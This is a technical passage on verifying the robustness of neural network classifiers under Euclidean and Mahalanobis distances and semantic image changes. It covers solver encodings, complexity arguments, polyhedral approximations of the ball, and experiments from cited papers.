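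The worst-case number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is about four billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) cites an improved way to remove variables, and newer solvers construct only the cells they need, but an image with 784 pixels still has far too many variables for these methods. Complete solvers of this kind are useful for small networks. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses one to check networks that certify the stability of a control system.

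Incremental linearisation avoids cells by replacing each product with a new variable and giving the resulting linear problem to an ordinary solver. If the solver finds no solution, the original problem has none either. If it finds a solution in which a new variable doesn't equal the product it replaced, the method adds linear inequalities that rule out the error, and the solver runs again.

In the toy query, s₁ and s₂ replace the squares, with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0.36. The first solution might be the point (0.6, 0.4) with both helper variables at 0. The true squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the method adds the tangents to the parabola at these two points:

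s₁ ≥ 1.2x₁ − 0.36 and s₂ ≥ 0.8x₂ − 0.16.

Since neither input exceeds 0.6 and their sum must be at least 1, these inequalities force s₁ + s₂ to be at least 0.44. The solver therefore returns unsatisfiable after one round. Each tangent stays valid for the rest of the search. However, a query near the critical radius may need very many tangents, or may never finish if the method requires exact values.

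dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, accepts a small error instead. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and dReal returns either "unsat", which means that the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that it has one after loosening the constraints by δ. With this concession, dReal can also handle exponentials and trigonometric functions, for which no exact procedure can exist in general.

For a robustness check, "unsat" is therefore a full proof, but "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. Suppose r² is 0.4995 in the toy query and δ is 0.001. The nearest tie has a squared distance of 0.5, so the network is robust, but the loosened query has a solution and dReal may return either answer. The user can check a "δ-sat" answer by running the network on the returned point and computing its distance. The tolerance also does not make the problem easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), which studies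 networks whose outputs become their next inputs, proves that a similar tolerance does not remove the worst-case hardness for smooth activation functions.

Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, ran dReal on very small classifiers. One predicted the sex of a cat from its height and weight, and two others, each with three hidden units, did the same for Olympic athletes. The experiments varied the networks' weights within a box rather than the inputs within a ball, so they give little evidence of how much computation a Euclidean query needs. Some of the numbers also look wrong. For the athlete classifier with ReLUs, the largest reported change in confidence falls from 0.166 to 0.0825 when the permitted change in the weights doubles, but the true maximum cannot fall because the larger box contains the smaller one.

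SSIM's degree-four polynomial would suit a solver designed for nonconvex constraints. *PolyAR* (2021) describes one that uses convex approximations to find boxes on which a polynomial is certain to be positive or negative, then refines the remaining regions. A SAT solver on top of it could handle the network's ReLU cases, but an image with hundreds of pixels would produce a great many boxes.

### What Marabou accepts

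Marabou's linear core cannot represent a square, but version 2.0 has constraints for several nonlinear functions. One of these, the "bi-linear" constraint, sets a variable equal to the product of two others, so it could presumably express a square if both factors are the same variable. Wu and colleagues list twelve types of constraint and the parts of the tool that support each.

| Type of constraint | Complete search | Proof certificates |
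|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, "or" of linear constraints | yes | yes |
| Rounding, clipping | yes | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh (smooth S-shaped functions) | no, but a refinement mode exists | no |
| Softmax, product of two variables | no | no |

Marabou uses products of variables in preprocessing and bound tightening, and can pass a convex relaxation of them to an external linear solver. These steps can prove a property by ruling out counterexamples, but when they fail to do so, Marabou's complete search cannot decide the query. Marabou is therefore not a complete verifier for queries that contain products.

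The relaxation is likely to be weak for images. A standard relaxation of a square uses the tangents at the two ends of the variable's range. If each change dᵢ lies between −r and r, these tangents give sᵢ ≥ 2r|dᵢ| − r², which has no effect until a pixel moves by more than r/2. All 784 pixels of an MNIST image can therefore move by r/2 at once, a Euclidean distance of 14r. With two inputs the relaxation loses little precision, and it proves the toy network robust for every radius below 2/3.

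The refinement mode uses incremental linearisation, which would be a natural way to tighten the approximation of the squares. In version 2.0 it supports only sigmoid and tanh, though Wu and colleagues say developers could extend it to other activation functions. They report no run with a squared distance on a classifier, and said in 2024 that they planned to add more nonlinear constraints.

### Does the Euclidean distance make the problem harder?

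Wurm proves that verifying robustness is in co-NP for the Manhattan and Chebyshev distances by showing that failures of robustness have short certificates. The proof relies on linear constraints, and he notes that it therefore fails for the Euclidean distance. He writes that moving to other p-metrics means going from NP to the existential theory of the reals, which is presumably a large gap. That class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A solution may have irrational coordinates with no short description, so nobody knows whether such problems always have short certificates.

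Wurm is right that his proof does not carry over as it stands. But the existential theory of the reals allows any number of polynomials of any degree, and the Euclidean query adds only one convex quadratic inequality. A small change to the proof seems to be enough. The following argument is a derivation, not a published theorem about neural networks, but it relies on published results about quadratic programming:

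1. As in Wurm's proof, the certificate records which ReLUs are active and which class k scores at least as high as the original class y.
2. With the ReLUs fixed, every unit is a linear function of x. The recorded choices and the condition f_k(x) ≥ f_y(x) become linear inequalities, which define a polyhedron.
3. The computer finds the point of this polyhedron nearest to c, by minimising (x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)².
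4. The certificate is valid if the minimum is at most r².

The third step is a convex quadratic programme, which minimises a convex quadratic function under linear constraints. *Convex quadratic sets and the complexity of mixed integer convex quadratic programming* (2023) cites the classical result that such programmes are solvable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the classification stays unchanged under the Euclidean distance therefore remains in co-NP. The same holds for the Mahalanobis distance after the change of variables.

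If a tie between classes does not count as a counterexample, a minimum of exactly r² requires one more check. Only one point of the polyhedron then lies within the radius, so the computer tests whether class k strictly wins at that point.

A theorem proved by Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro (2014) in *Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* leads to the same conclusion without fixing the ReLUs first. It covers systems of linear constraints with a single quadratic inequality, which need not be convex, where some variables must be integers. Any such system that has a solution also has one with a short description. A Euclidean robustness query has this form when a 0–1 variable records the state of each ReLU.

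The Euclidean problem is also at least as hard as the Chebyshev version. Wurm shows how to add layers that map every point of a Euclidean ball into the Manhattan or Chebyshev region of an existing query while leaving that region unchanged, so a fast Euclidean verifier would also solve the original query. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking an upper limit on a single output is co-NP-hard even with one hidden layer, for any input region that contains an open set, such as a Euclidean ball. Switching to the Euclidean distance therefore does not raise the problem's worst-case complexity class.

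### A Euclidean bound on the output

The derivation covers the property that a network keeps the same class. It does not extend to Wurm's other property, a limit δ on the change in the outputs, when that change is measured by Euclidean distance. The query then sets a lower limit on a sum of squares, which defines a nonconvex region.

Fixing the ReLUs no longer leaves an easy problem, because the solver would have to maximise a convex function instead of minimising one. *The Mixed Integer Trust Region Problem* (2024) cites a proof by Pardalos and Vavasis that quadratic programming is NP-hard even when the function curves downwards in only one direction.

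A hard problem can still have short certificates. If the input distance is Chebyshev or Manhattan and only the output distance is Euclidean, the query has one quadratic inequality. Vavasis proved that quadratic programming is in NP, a result Del Pia and colleagues restate. His theorem covers this query and doesn't require convexity, so the property stays in co-NP. If both distances are Euclidean, the query has two quadratic inequalities, and the theorem allows only one. Del Pia and colleagues give examples where two such inequalities have only extremely long solutions, but those examples use whole numbers of unlimited size, while a robustness query needs only 0–1 variables. A different proof might still place the property in co-NP.

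A user can often avoid the difficulty by measuring the output change with the Chebyshev distance. For ten scores, the Euclidean distance is at most √10 times the Chebyshev distance, so proving that no score changes by more than δ/√10 also proves that the Euclidean change is at most δ. The input distance can remain Euclidean.

### Case splits above a convex solver

The co-NP argument also suggests solving the query by separating the choice of active ReLUs, which is hard because there are so many combinations, from the search for the nearest point, which is a routine convex problem. General polynomial solvers, such as those based on cylindrical decomposition, do not benefit from this separation because they search a space for cells when one inequality and a set of planes would be enough.

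An SMT solver can handle true-or-false variables separately from constraints on real numbers. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) describes this approach in IMHOTEP-SMT, a solver that identifies which of a system's sensors an attacker has taken over. A SAT solver proposes an assignment for the true-or-false variables, and a convex solver checks whether the corresponding constraints on real numbers can all be satisfied. If they cannot, the convex solver returns a reason, which becomes a new constraint for the SAT solver.

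The true-or-false variables would record which ReLUs are active. Suppose the convex solver finds that every misclassified input lies beyond the radius when ReLU 3 is active and ReLU 7 is inactive. The SAT solver then excludes that combination, whatever the other ReLUs do. The toy network has only two cases to check. If its ReLU is inactive, class B scores 0 and cannot tie. If it is active, the nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance to that point is 0.5, which exceeds 0.6² = 0.36, so there is no counterexample at radius 0.6.

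Mixed-integer quadratic programming applies the same idea in an optimisation program. Each ReLU gets a 0–1 variable, and allowing these variables to take fractional values gives a convex problem. If the minimum squared distance in this problem is above r², the network is robust. Otherwise, the solver splits on one of the variables and repeats. The squared distance adds no variables to split on. Commercial solvers support this method, and a later section compares its running times with other exact methods.

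GeoCert, from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), searches in order of distance from c. Fixing which ReLUs are active restricts the input to a polyhedron on which the network is linear, and these polyhedra fill the input space. *FairProof* (2024) applies the Euclidean version to fairness and lists the steps. GeoCert starts in the polyhedron that contains c, computes the distance from c to each of its faces, and takes the nearest face. If that face lies on the boundary between two classes, its distance is the answer. If not, GeoCert adds the faces of the polyhedron on the other side to its list and again takes the nearest. Computing each distance requires solving a small quadratic programme. If an adversarial example is already known, GeoCert can ignore all faces further from c than that example.

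### Exact squares in quantised networks

Many deployed networks are quantised, which means they store their weights and the values of their units as small integers, often of 4 to 8 bits, to save memory and time. Each unit adds up products of integers, shifts the sum to the right to round it, and limits the result to a fixed range. A robustness proof for the original real-valued network may not hold for the quantised one, because rounding can change the predicted class.

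SMT solvers can model this arithmetic exactly with bit-vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of bits. The solver usually turns each operation into a circuit of true-or-false variables and passes the result to a SAT solver. A squared distance is then an integer, and the encoding needs no tangents, tolerances or irrational coordinates.

The user has to reserve enough bits for the squared Euclidean distance, which can reach 784 × 255² = 50,979,600 between two 8-bit images with 784 pixels and so needs 26 bits. Bit-vector arithmetic silently drops any bits that do not fit. If 256 pixels each change by 16, the squared distance is 65,536, which a 16-bit variable stores as 0, and the solver would treat a distant image as identical to the original. Limiting how much each pixel can change reduces the number of bits needed. At a Euclidean radius of 4, no pixel can change by more than 4, so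 with this limit the sum is at most 784 × 4² = 12,544, which fits into 14 bits.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, remark that bit-vectors can express the Manhattan and Euclidean distances, though this may increase running time. One reason is that the Euclidean distance requires squaring an unknown number for every pixel. Each square needs a larger circuit than a multiplication inside the network, where one factor is always a fixed weight and a circuit can build the product from a few shifts and additions.

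Their experiments used only the Chebyshev distance. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 96 hidden units, their encoding solved all 99 queries at radius 1 and 54 of 97 at radius 4. The best earlier encoding solved 92 at radius 1 and only 1 at radius 4. Most of the improvement came from computing a range for each unit and removing the parts of its activation function that it could never reach. Without this simplification, the number of solved queries across all radii fell from 318 to 88. A Euclidean query at a large radius would lose much of this advantage, because separate pixel ranges approximate a Euclidean ball poorly.

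Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder in the worst case than verifying networks over real numbers. Their proof uses variables with exponentially many bits. At a fixed width such as 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of integers that we can check by running the network and computing the distance. Verifying robustness at that width is therefore in co-NP for the Euclidean distance, SSIM and any other measure that a computer can evaluate quickly. SSIM would still be hard for a solver to handle in practice, since clearing its denominators for a whole MNIST image produces integers of more than 70 bits.

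## The case for approximating the distance with linear constraints

If a solver accepts only linear constraints, users can replace the Euclidean ball with a polytope. Few neural network verifiers can handle the quadratic constraints needed to encode the ball exactly. If the network is also robust slightly beyond the chosen radius, the solver can prove robustness on a slightly larger polytope that contains the ball, and this proof also covers the ball.

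### Proofs from outside, counterexamples from inside

As with the Chebyshev box, a proof over any outer approximation (a region that contains the ball) also covers the ball, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it lies outside the ball. Any counterexample in an inner approximation (a region inside the ball) is genuine, but a proof over that region leaves the rest of the ball unchecked. If the solver finds only spurious counterexamples in the outer region and none in the inner one, the user needs closer approximations.

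The box is the simplest outer approximation, but for the toy network at Euclidean radius 0.6 it contains spurious counterexamples such as (0.6, 0.4). One Manhattan constraint solves the problem. For a given Euclidean distance, the sum of the changes is largest when all the changes are equal, so a Euclidean ball of radius r lies inside the Manhattan ball of radius r√n. With two features this is 0.6√2, or 0.849 when rounded up. Under the constraint |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.849, the sum x₁ + x₂ cannot reach 1, and the solver proves robustness. (Rounding down would cut off a sliver of the ball and make the proof invalid.)

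The box and the Manhattan ball intersect in an octagon whose sides touch the circle. With this octagon, a solver can prove the toy network robust up to the true limit of about 0.707, because one of the octagon's sides faces the direction in which x₁ + x₂ grows fastest. If class B scored ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) instead, the octagon would overstate class B's largest score by about 8 per cent.

The approximation gets looser as the number of features grows. For an MNIST image, the combined region still contains images at a Euclidean distance of 5.3r, in which 28 pixels each change by r. The box alone contains images as far away as 28r. The combined region needs 784 helper variables but no case splits.

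Searching a smaller region inside the Euclidean ball can confirm that a network is not robust. The toy network is not robust at radius 0.72, and the box of radius 0.509, which lies inside the Euclidean ball, contains the counterexample (0.5, 0.5). The Manhattan ball of radius 0.72 also lies inside the Euclidean ball but contains no counterexample, so it can be worth trying more than one inner region.

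### DeepSafe's clusters

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an inner approximation in *DeepSafe* because they could not encode the Euclidean distance in Reluplex. They wanted to check regions where, judging by the data, all inputs should have the same label, rather than balls of arbitrary size around single inputs. To find such regions, they modified k-means, a method that groups data points around k centres. They began with as many clusters as labels and kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one label until none did. They set each cluster's radius to the average distance of its members from the centre, not the largest, because labels near the edge are less certain.

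They applied this to one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which has five inputs and chooses between five turning advisories. Clustering about 2.66 million labelled inputs by Euclidean distance gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member. For each of the 40 densest, Reluplex searched within the radius for an input where the network would rank another label above the cluster's, checking one label at a time, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster. The radius was a Euclidean distance, but the query used it as a Manhattan distance.

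Reluplex proved 18 clusters safe against every other label. For nine it proved safety against some labels and ran out of time on the rest, and for three it reached no result. It found adversarial inputs in six. The paper does not account for the remaining four of the 40 clusters. The network's developers then suggested looking only for adversarial inputs that shared three of their five values with nearby, correctly classified inputs. Under this restriction, two of the six clusters had no such inputs. Experts accepted the examples in the other four as valid but described them as border cases of little importance.

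The Manhattan distance is at least the Euclidean distance, so the Manhattan ball that Reluplex checks lies inside the Euclidean cluster. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but a proof covers only the part of the cluster that Reluplex checked. Gopinath and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although they state the inequality the wrong way round when they justify changing the distance.

In five dimensions, a Manhattan ball of radius r has a volume of 2⁵r⁵/5!, or about 0.27r⁵, and a Euclidean ball of the same radius has a volume of 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.26r⁵. Each of the 18 safety proofs therefore covers only about 5 per cent of the cluster's volume. A proof is guaranteed to cover every direction only out to r/√5, or about 0.45r, from the centre. Most of the cluster's data points probably lie further out, since r is their average distance from it.

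An outer approximation could have covered the whole cluster. In five dimensions, the intersection of the box of radius r and the Manhattan ball of radius r√5 has 2.1 times the volume of the Euclidean ball of radius r. But its volume is about 41 times what Reluplex searched, and 12 of the 40 clusters had already timed out, so some of the 18 proofs would probably have failed.

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues also used the Manhattan distance for the clustering, so the query matched the clusters exactly. Reluplex found adversarial inputs in all ten of the densest clusters. In eight of them, it found one for every wrong label, and in the other two, it found one for all but one wrong label.

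### Planes added on demand

Instead of choosing a fine approximation in advance, the user can start with the box and tighten it only where the solver finds a spurious counterexample. Suppose it returns a point p at Euclidean distance D from the centre, with D greater than r. One inequality removes p:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)(xᵢ − cᵢ) ≤ rD.

The inequality's boundary is the plane that touches the ball at the point nearest to p. Every x in the ball satisfies the inequality, but p does not, because setting x = p makes the left side D². This plane needs no helper variables, unlike the tangents in the previous section, which bounded the square of each feature separately.

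For the toy network at radius 0.6, the spurious counterexample (0.6, 0.4) has D ≈ 0.721, which gives

0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≤ 0.433.

Any remaining counterexample would need x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 with neither input above 0.6, which makes the left side at least 0.48, so the solver finishes after one plane. At radius 0.7, which is nearer the limit, the solver might return (0.7, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.7), then (0.5, 0.5), and finish only after the third plane.

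The loop always ends if the user accepts any counterexample within, say, 1.01r. Every other counterexample lies more than 0.01r outside the ball, and its plane removes all points within 0.01r of it. Later counterexamples are therefore at least 0.01r from earlier ones, so the box can contain only finitely many, though that number can be enormous. By a standard estimate from convex geometry, a region in 784 dimensions needs more than 10¹⁴⁰ flat faces to fit a ball to within 10 per cent in every direction. The method is practical only if the spurious counterexamples lie in a few directions.

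*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses a similar loop with Marabou, but to refine sigmoid activation functions rather than a distance. It starts with two linear bounds per sigmoid and adds tighter ones only where a spurious counterexample departs from the true curve. The first round adds at most 30 bounds, and the limit doubles each round. In one MNIST setup, the loop raised the mean size of the largest provable perturbation from 0.139 to 0.157, while the mean running time rose from 7.8 to 84.1 seconds. Giving every sigmoid a fine approximation from the start was much slower. Because a sigmoid is not convex, excluding a point can require a bound with two pieces, and therefore a case split. A single plane is enough to exclude a point outside a ball, which suggests that the approach would work at least as well for distances.

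Marabou users would have to write the loop themselves, because the solver's own refinement mode does not cover distances. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou avoids adding equations once a run has started, because doing so would require recomputing the whole simplex table. Adding a plane therefore probably requires restarting the search.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that verifiers running on GPUs would need to solve a linear program on the CPU to find an exact spurious counterexample, which would slow them down severely. The paper instead takes the point that minimises a linear bound the verifier has already computed.

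### Folding a circle

Helper variables can describe a region with a vast number of faces in relatively few inequalities. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski used this in 2001 to approximate a Euclidean ball to any accuracy. Kocuk (2019), in *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, sets out the construction, which begins with two features and a centre at (0, 0):

1. Take the absolute values of both coordinates. The point now lies at an angle between 0 and 90 degrees above the horizontal axis.
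2. Rotate it clockwise by 45 degrees and take the absolute value of the second coordinate. This folds the lower half of the range onto the upper half, and the angle is now between 0 and 45 degrees.
3. Rotate by 22.5 degrees and fold again, then by 11.25 degrees, and so on. Each fold halves the range of angles.
4. When the point is almost on the horizontal axis, its first coordinate is almost equal to its distance from the centre. Require that coordinate to be at most r, and the second coordinate to stay within the remaining angle.

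Rotating and folding do not change the distance from the centre. A rotation is linear, and each absolute value can be encoded with two inequalities and a helper variable, as in the Manhattan encoding. The point (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.707, 0.141) after the first 45-degree rotation and fold, and (0.707, 0.140) after the next. Its first coordinate now exceeds 0.6, so the constraints exclude it from the ball of radius 0.6.

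Two folds produce an octagon, and each further fold doubles the number of sides. After six folds the polygon has 128 sides, and its corners lie only 0.03 per cent outside the circle.

For more than two features, the construction approximates the length of each pair of changes, then pairs up these lengths and repeats until one number remains. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image need 783 pairs on ten levels. With six folds per pair, the errors compound over these levels to about 0.3 per cent. Kocuk counts 2ν + 3 variables and 3ν + 6 constraints for a pair with ν folds, so the image needs 11,745 variables and 18,792 constraints. A seventh fold would add 1,566 variables and 2,349 constraints and cut the error to about a quarter of its size.

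The size therefore grows with the number of features, n, times the logarithm of the accuracy. In *Extended Formulations in Mixed Integer Conic Quadratic Programming* (2015), the size is proportional to n ln(K/ε), where K is the number of levels and ε the permitted error. In *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), it is proportional to n ln(2/ε), which does not depend on K. That version uses more folds on the higher levels, where there are few pairs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that no construction can be smaller by more than a constant factor.

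Most of the coefficients are irrational, starting with the cosine of 45 degrees, so a solver that calculates with exact fractions cannot use them directly. Kocuk replaces the angles with slightly larger ones whose sines and cosines are fractions. The first can be the angle of about 46.4 degrees in the right-angled triangle with sides 20, 21 and 29. For two features and an accuracy of 0.001 per cent, the original version and Kocuk's both take nine folds, and the largest integer in Kocuk's is 121,525.

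Solvers that use floating-point numbers may have trouble with many folds. *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* (2026) proves that the constraints become exponentially ill-conditioned as folds are added, which can magnify rounding errors. It also conjectures that every linear approximation of a disk becomes ill-conditioned as its accuracy improves. Six folds are few, so this is more of a concern for users who want very high accuracy.

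### Squares in pieces

Zhu's (2021) bachelor's thesis, *Incorporating nonlinear distance metrics in mixed integer linear programming formulations*, approximates the square of each pixel's change with straight segments. The segments join points on the parabola, so they lie above it. With breakpoints at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a change of 0.375 has a true square of 0.141, but the approximation gives 0.156. Overstating the distance makes the region smaller than the ball, so this is an inner approximation.

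Zhu searched for the nearest adversarial examples to 100 MNIST images, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The results below are for a network with 46 hidden units.

| Breakpoints per pixel | Mean overstatement of the distance | Images solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.33% | 95 | 58 s |
| 17 | 1.39% | 91 | 99 s |
| 33 | 0.83% | 62 | 192 s |

The overstatement is how far the approximate distance exceeds the true distance for the image the solver found. It does not measure how much closer the nearest adversarial example might be.

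Much of the extra time may have been avoidable. Zhu used a binary variable for every breakpoint of every pixel (25,872 variables with 33 breakpoints per pixel) to keep the solver on a single segment. Because the parabola is convex, a solver minimising the distance would choose the right segment without these variables. A distance that sums the square roots of the changes would need them, because the square root is not convex.

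The objective values in the thesis also look wrong. For the smallest network they rise from 11.12 with 5 breakpoints to 16.94 with 33, although finer segments can only lower the minimum. Both values exceed 7.70, the mean smallest Manhattan distance Zhu reports for the same images, although the smallest Euclidean distance cannot exceed the smallest Manhattan distance. The larger numbers may be the Manhattan distances of images chosen by the Euclidean criterion.

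A proof over the whole ball requires tangents below the parabola instead of segments above it. With evenly spaced tangents, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 per cent for an MNIST image would take about 200 inequalities per pixel, or 155,000 in total. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's construction achieves an error of 0.3 per cent with fewer than 19,000 inequalities.

### A rotated box for fairness

Some fairness checks use a linear approximation of the Mahalanobis distance. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. It requires the network's outputs to differ by at most δ for every pair of people x′ and x″ within distance ε of each other. The distance can give little or no weight to sensitive features such as race and sex. Unlike local robustness, this property has no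 fixed centre, so the solver has to search over both x′ and x″.

With M as the matrix that defines the distance, the condition is (x′ − x″)ᵀM(x′ − x″) ≤ ε². Benussi and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that they line up with the axes of this ellipsoid. If zᵢ is the difference between the two people along axis i and λᵢ the corresponding eigenvalue of M, the condition becomes

λ₁z₁² + … + λₙzₙ² ≤ ε².

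No term λᵢzᵢ² can exceed ε², so |zᵢ| ≤ ε/√λᵢ for every i. These linear inequalities describe a rotated box around the ellipsoid. If an eigenvalue λᵢ is 0, the distance does not depend on zᵢ, so zᵢ has no such bound.

Rotating the box can prove robustness for larger radii. For the toy network from the previous section, with two features of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary box around the Mahalanobis ball proves robustness for radii below 0.5. The rotated box proves it for every radius below the true limit of about 0.527, because one of its axes points in the direction in which x₁ + x₂ grows.

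Benussi and colleagues print ε² instead of ε in these limits when they give the full mixed-integer program. At ε = 0.2 this would shrink the box to a fifth of its correct width, so the box would no longer contain the ellipsoid and a proof would not cover the whole ellipsoid. It is probably a misprint, since the derivation is correct, and readers can check the published code.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units on four data sets about income, credit and crime, with a time limit of 180 seconds. The program computes an upper bound on the largest difference in output, which remains valid even if the solver stops early. For every network trained simply by leaving out the sensitive features, the bound exceeded 0.5 once ε reached 0.25. Benussi and colleagues take this to mean that two people that similar would get different decisions. But the result comes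 from an outer approximation, so the worst pair may lie in a corner of the rotated box, further apart than ε. Computing the Mahalanobis distance between the two people that the solver returns would show whether they are within ε of each other. If they are not, the user can add the constraint √λ₁|z₁| + … + √λₙ|zₙ| ≤ ε√n, which cuts off the corners as the Manhattan constraint did for the toy network.

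## The case for describing the permitted change instead of a distance

Dimming the light in a room changes every pixel of a photograph, often by a lot, but a single number can describe the whole change. A pixel distance large enough to permit this change would also permit many that have nothing to do with lighting. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) raises a similar objection to local robustness in general, which varies each input element independently and so does not capture coordinated changes to many elements. The alternative is to have the solver search over the parameters of the change, such as an angle or a blur strength. The search region is then a small box again, even when the images are far apart in pixel distance.

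### Brightness and contrast

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes the permitted change with a function g that takes the original image c and a few parameters and returns the altered image. It measures the size of the change by the parameters alone. Placing g in front of the classifier gives a longer network that takes the parameters as inputs and treats c as a constant. Ordinary pixel distances are the special case with one parameter per pixel.

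To change brightness by β and contrast by a factor of 1 + γ, the added layer computes

vᵢ = (1 + γ)cᵢ + β for every pixel i.

The product γcᵢ is linear because cᵢ is a known number. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs per pixel can cut off anything outside that range:

xᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ) − ReLU(vᵢ − 1).

A value of 1.3 becomes 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and a negative value becomes 0. The solver needs to split on these ReLUs only where vᵢ can cross 0 or 1, so mid-grey pixels need no splits when the change is small. The encoding is exact, and any solver for ReLU networks can use it.

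In the toy network, contrast has no effect at the centre (0, 0), and a brightness change of β moves both inputs to β. Class B ties with A at β = 0.5, which is also the least Chebyshev distance, because the worst change for this network happens to be uniform. If B's score were ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) instead, the least Chebyshev distance would be 0.25, but no brightness change could alter the class.

A query with so few inputs can be very easy. If brightness is the only parameter and no pixel reaches the end of its range, the input of each unit in the first hidden layer is linear in β and changes sign at most once. The 32 hidden units of Joosse's digit classifier would then divide the range of β into at most 33 intervals, with linear scores on each. Comparing the scores at the 34 end points would answer the query without a solver, whereas a box of pixels allows up to 2³² combinations of active and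 inactive ReLUs. Deeper networks can have many more intervals, but halving the range of a single parameter is still an effective way to split the problem.

Mohapatra and colleagues encode hue, saturation and lightness in the same way. As the hue of a colour moves around the colour wheel, the amount of red stays at its maximum for a while, falls in a straight line, stays at its minimum and rises again, so one ReLU for each of the four points where the slope changes reproduces it exactly. They tested this on 200 images per network with incomplete verifiers based on linear bounds. For a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 units, giving each pixel its own range proved robustness to hue changes of 1.7 degrees on average. Using the added layer raised this to 21 degrees, and also splitting the range of hues into pieces raised it to 58. A grid search found misclassified images at 87 degrees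 on average, so the true average limit lies between 58 and 87 degrees.

### Blur and camera shake

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. A small grid of weights called a kernel specifies the sum, and the operation is called a convolution. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the kernel depend on a strength z between 0 and 1. For a 3 by 3 kernel that imitates camera shake along a diagonal, the weights are

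- 1 − 2z/3 for the pixel itself,
- z/3 for each of its two neighbours on the diagonal,
- 0 for the other six neighbours.

At z = 0 the image is unchanged. At z = 1, a single white pixel on a black background becomes three pixels of brightness 1/3.

Every weight has the form az + b, so the kernel is Az + B for two constant grids A and B. Writing ∗ for convolution, the altered image is

c ∗ (Az + B) = (c ∗ A)z + (c ∗ B).

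Both convolutions on the right involve only constants, so ordinary software can compute them before the solver starts. The result is a linear layer with a single input, z, and no ReLUs. Sharpening works the same way, but it can push pixels outside their valid range. The user can prevent this by adding the two ReLUs per pixel from the brightness encoding.

Brückner and Lomuscio ran these queries with Venus, a verifier that combines mixed-integer programming with bound propagation, and split the range of z where necessary. They ran 45 queries on MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 units, and 50 on ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 11.7 million weights. The table shows how many cases Venus proved robust when z could take any value from 0 to 1.

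| Change | MNIST, 3 × 3 kernel (of 45) | MNIST, 9 × 9 kernel (of 45) | ResNet18, 3 × 3 kernel (of 50) | ResNet18, 9 × 9 kernel (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
| Camera shake at 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Camera shake at 135° | 42 | 13 | 35 | 21 |
| Even blur in all directions | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |

Venus found a counterexample in all the other cases and never reached the limit of 1,800 seconds. Complete answers are unusual for a network as large as ResNet18, and they were possible here mainly because there was only a single input. The results also show weaknesses that a pixel distance would hide, such as the difference between the two shake angles on MNIST.

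The kernel Az + B is a mixture of "no change" and the full blur, so as z grows, the image moves along a straight line from the original to the fully blurred version. The guarantee covers only images on that line. A shorter camera shake, which smears the image over fewer pixels, generally produces an image that is not on it. A user who cares about shakes of several lengths and angles needs a separate query for each.

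Brückner and Lomuscio compared their encoding with an older method that covers all kernels of a given size whose weights are non-negative and add to 1. The older method lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. On four sets of networks, with 197 cases for each kernel size, it did not prove robustness in any case. Most runs ended with a counterexample, but this may be an image that no blur could produce, because a real blur applies the same kernel everywhere.

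A middle way is to make the kernel's weights the solver's variables. A 3 by 3 kernel then has nine inputs, and the altered image is still linear in them because the original image is fixed. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) presents VeriDou, a framework that allows continuous ranges of kernels and adds independent noise to each pixel. In its tests on motion blur, between 156 and 185 cases were proved robust with restricted kernels, and between 53 and 126 with both kinds of change together. The drop is unsurprising because the second property is stronger and again has one noise variable per pixel. Still, one query can evidently combine a description of the change with a distance. The noise could also have a Manhattan limit, using the helper variables from the earlier section.

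### Why rotation is harder

To rotate an image by an angle θ, software works out where each pixel of the new image lies in the old one. For a pixel at position (i, j) relative to the centre, that point is

(i cos θ − j sin θ, j cos θ + i sin θ).

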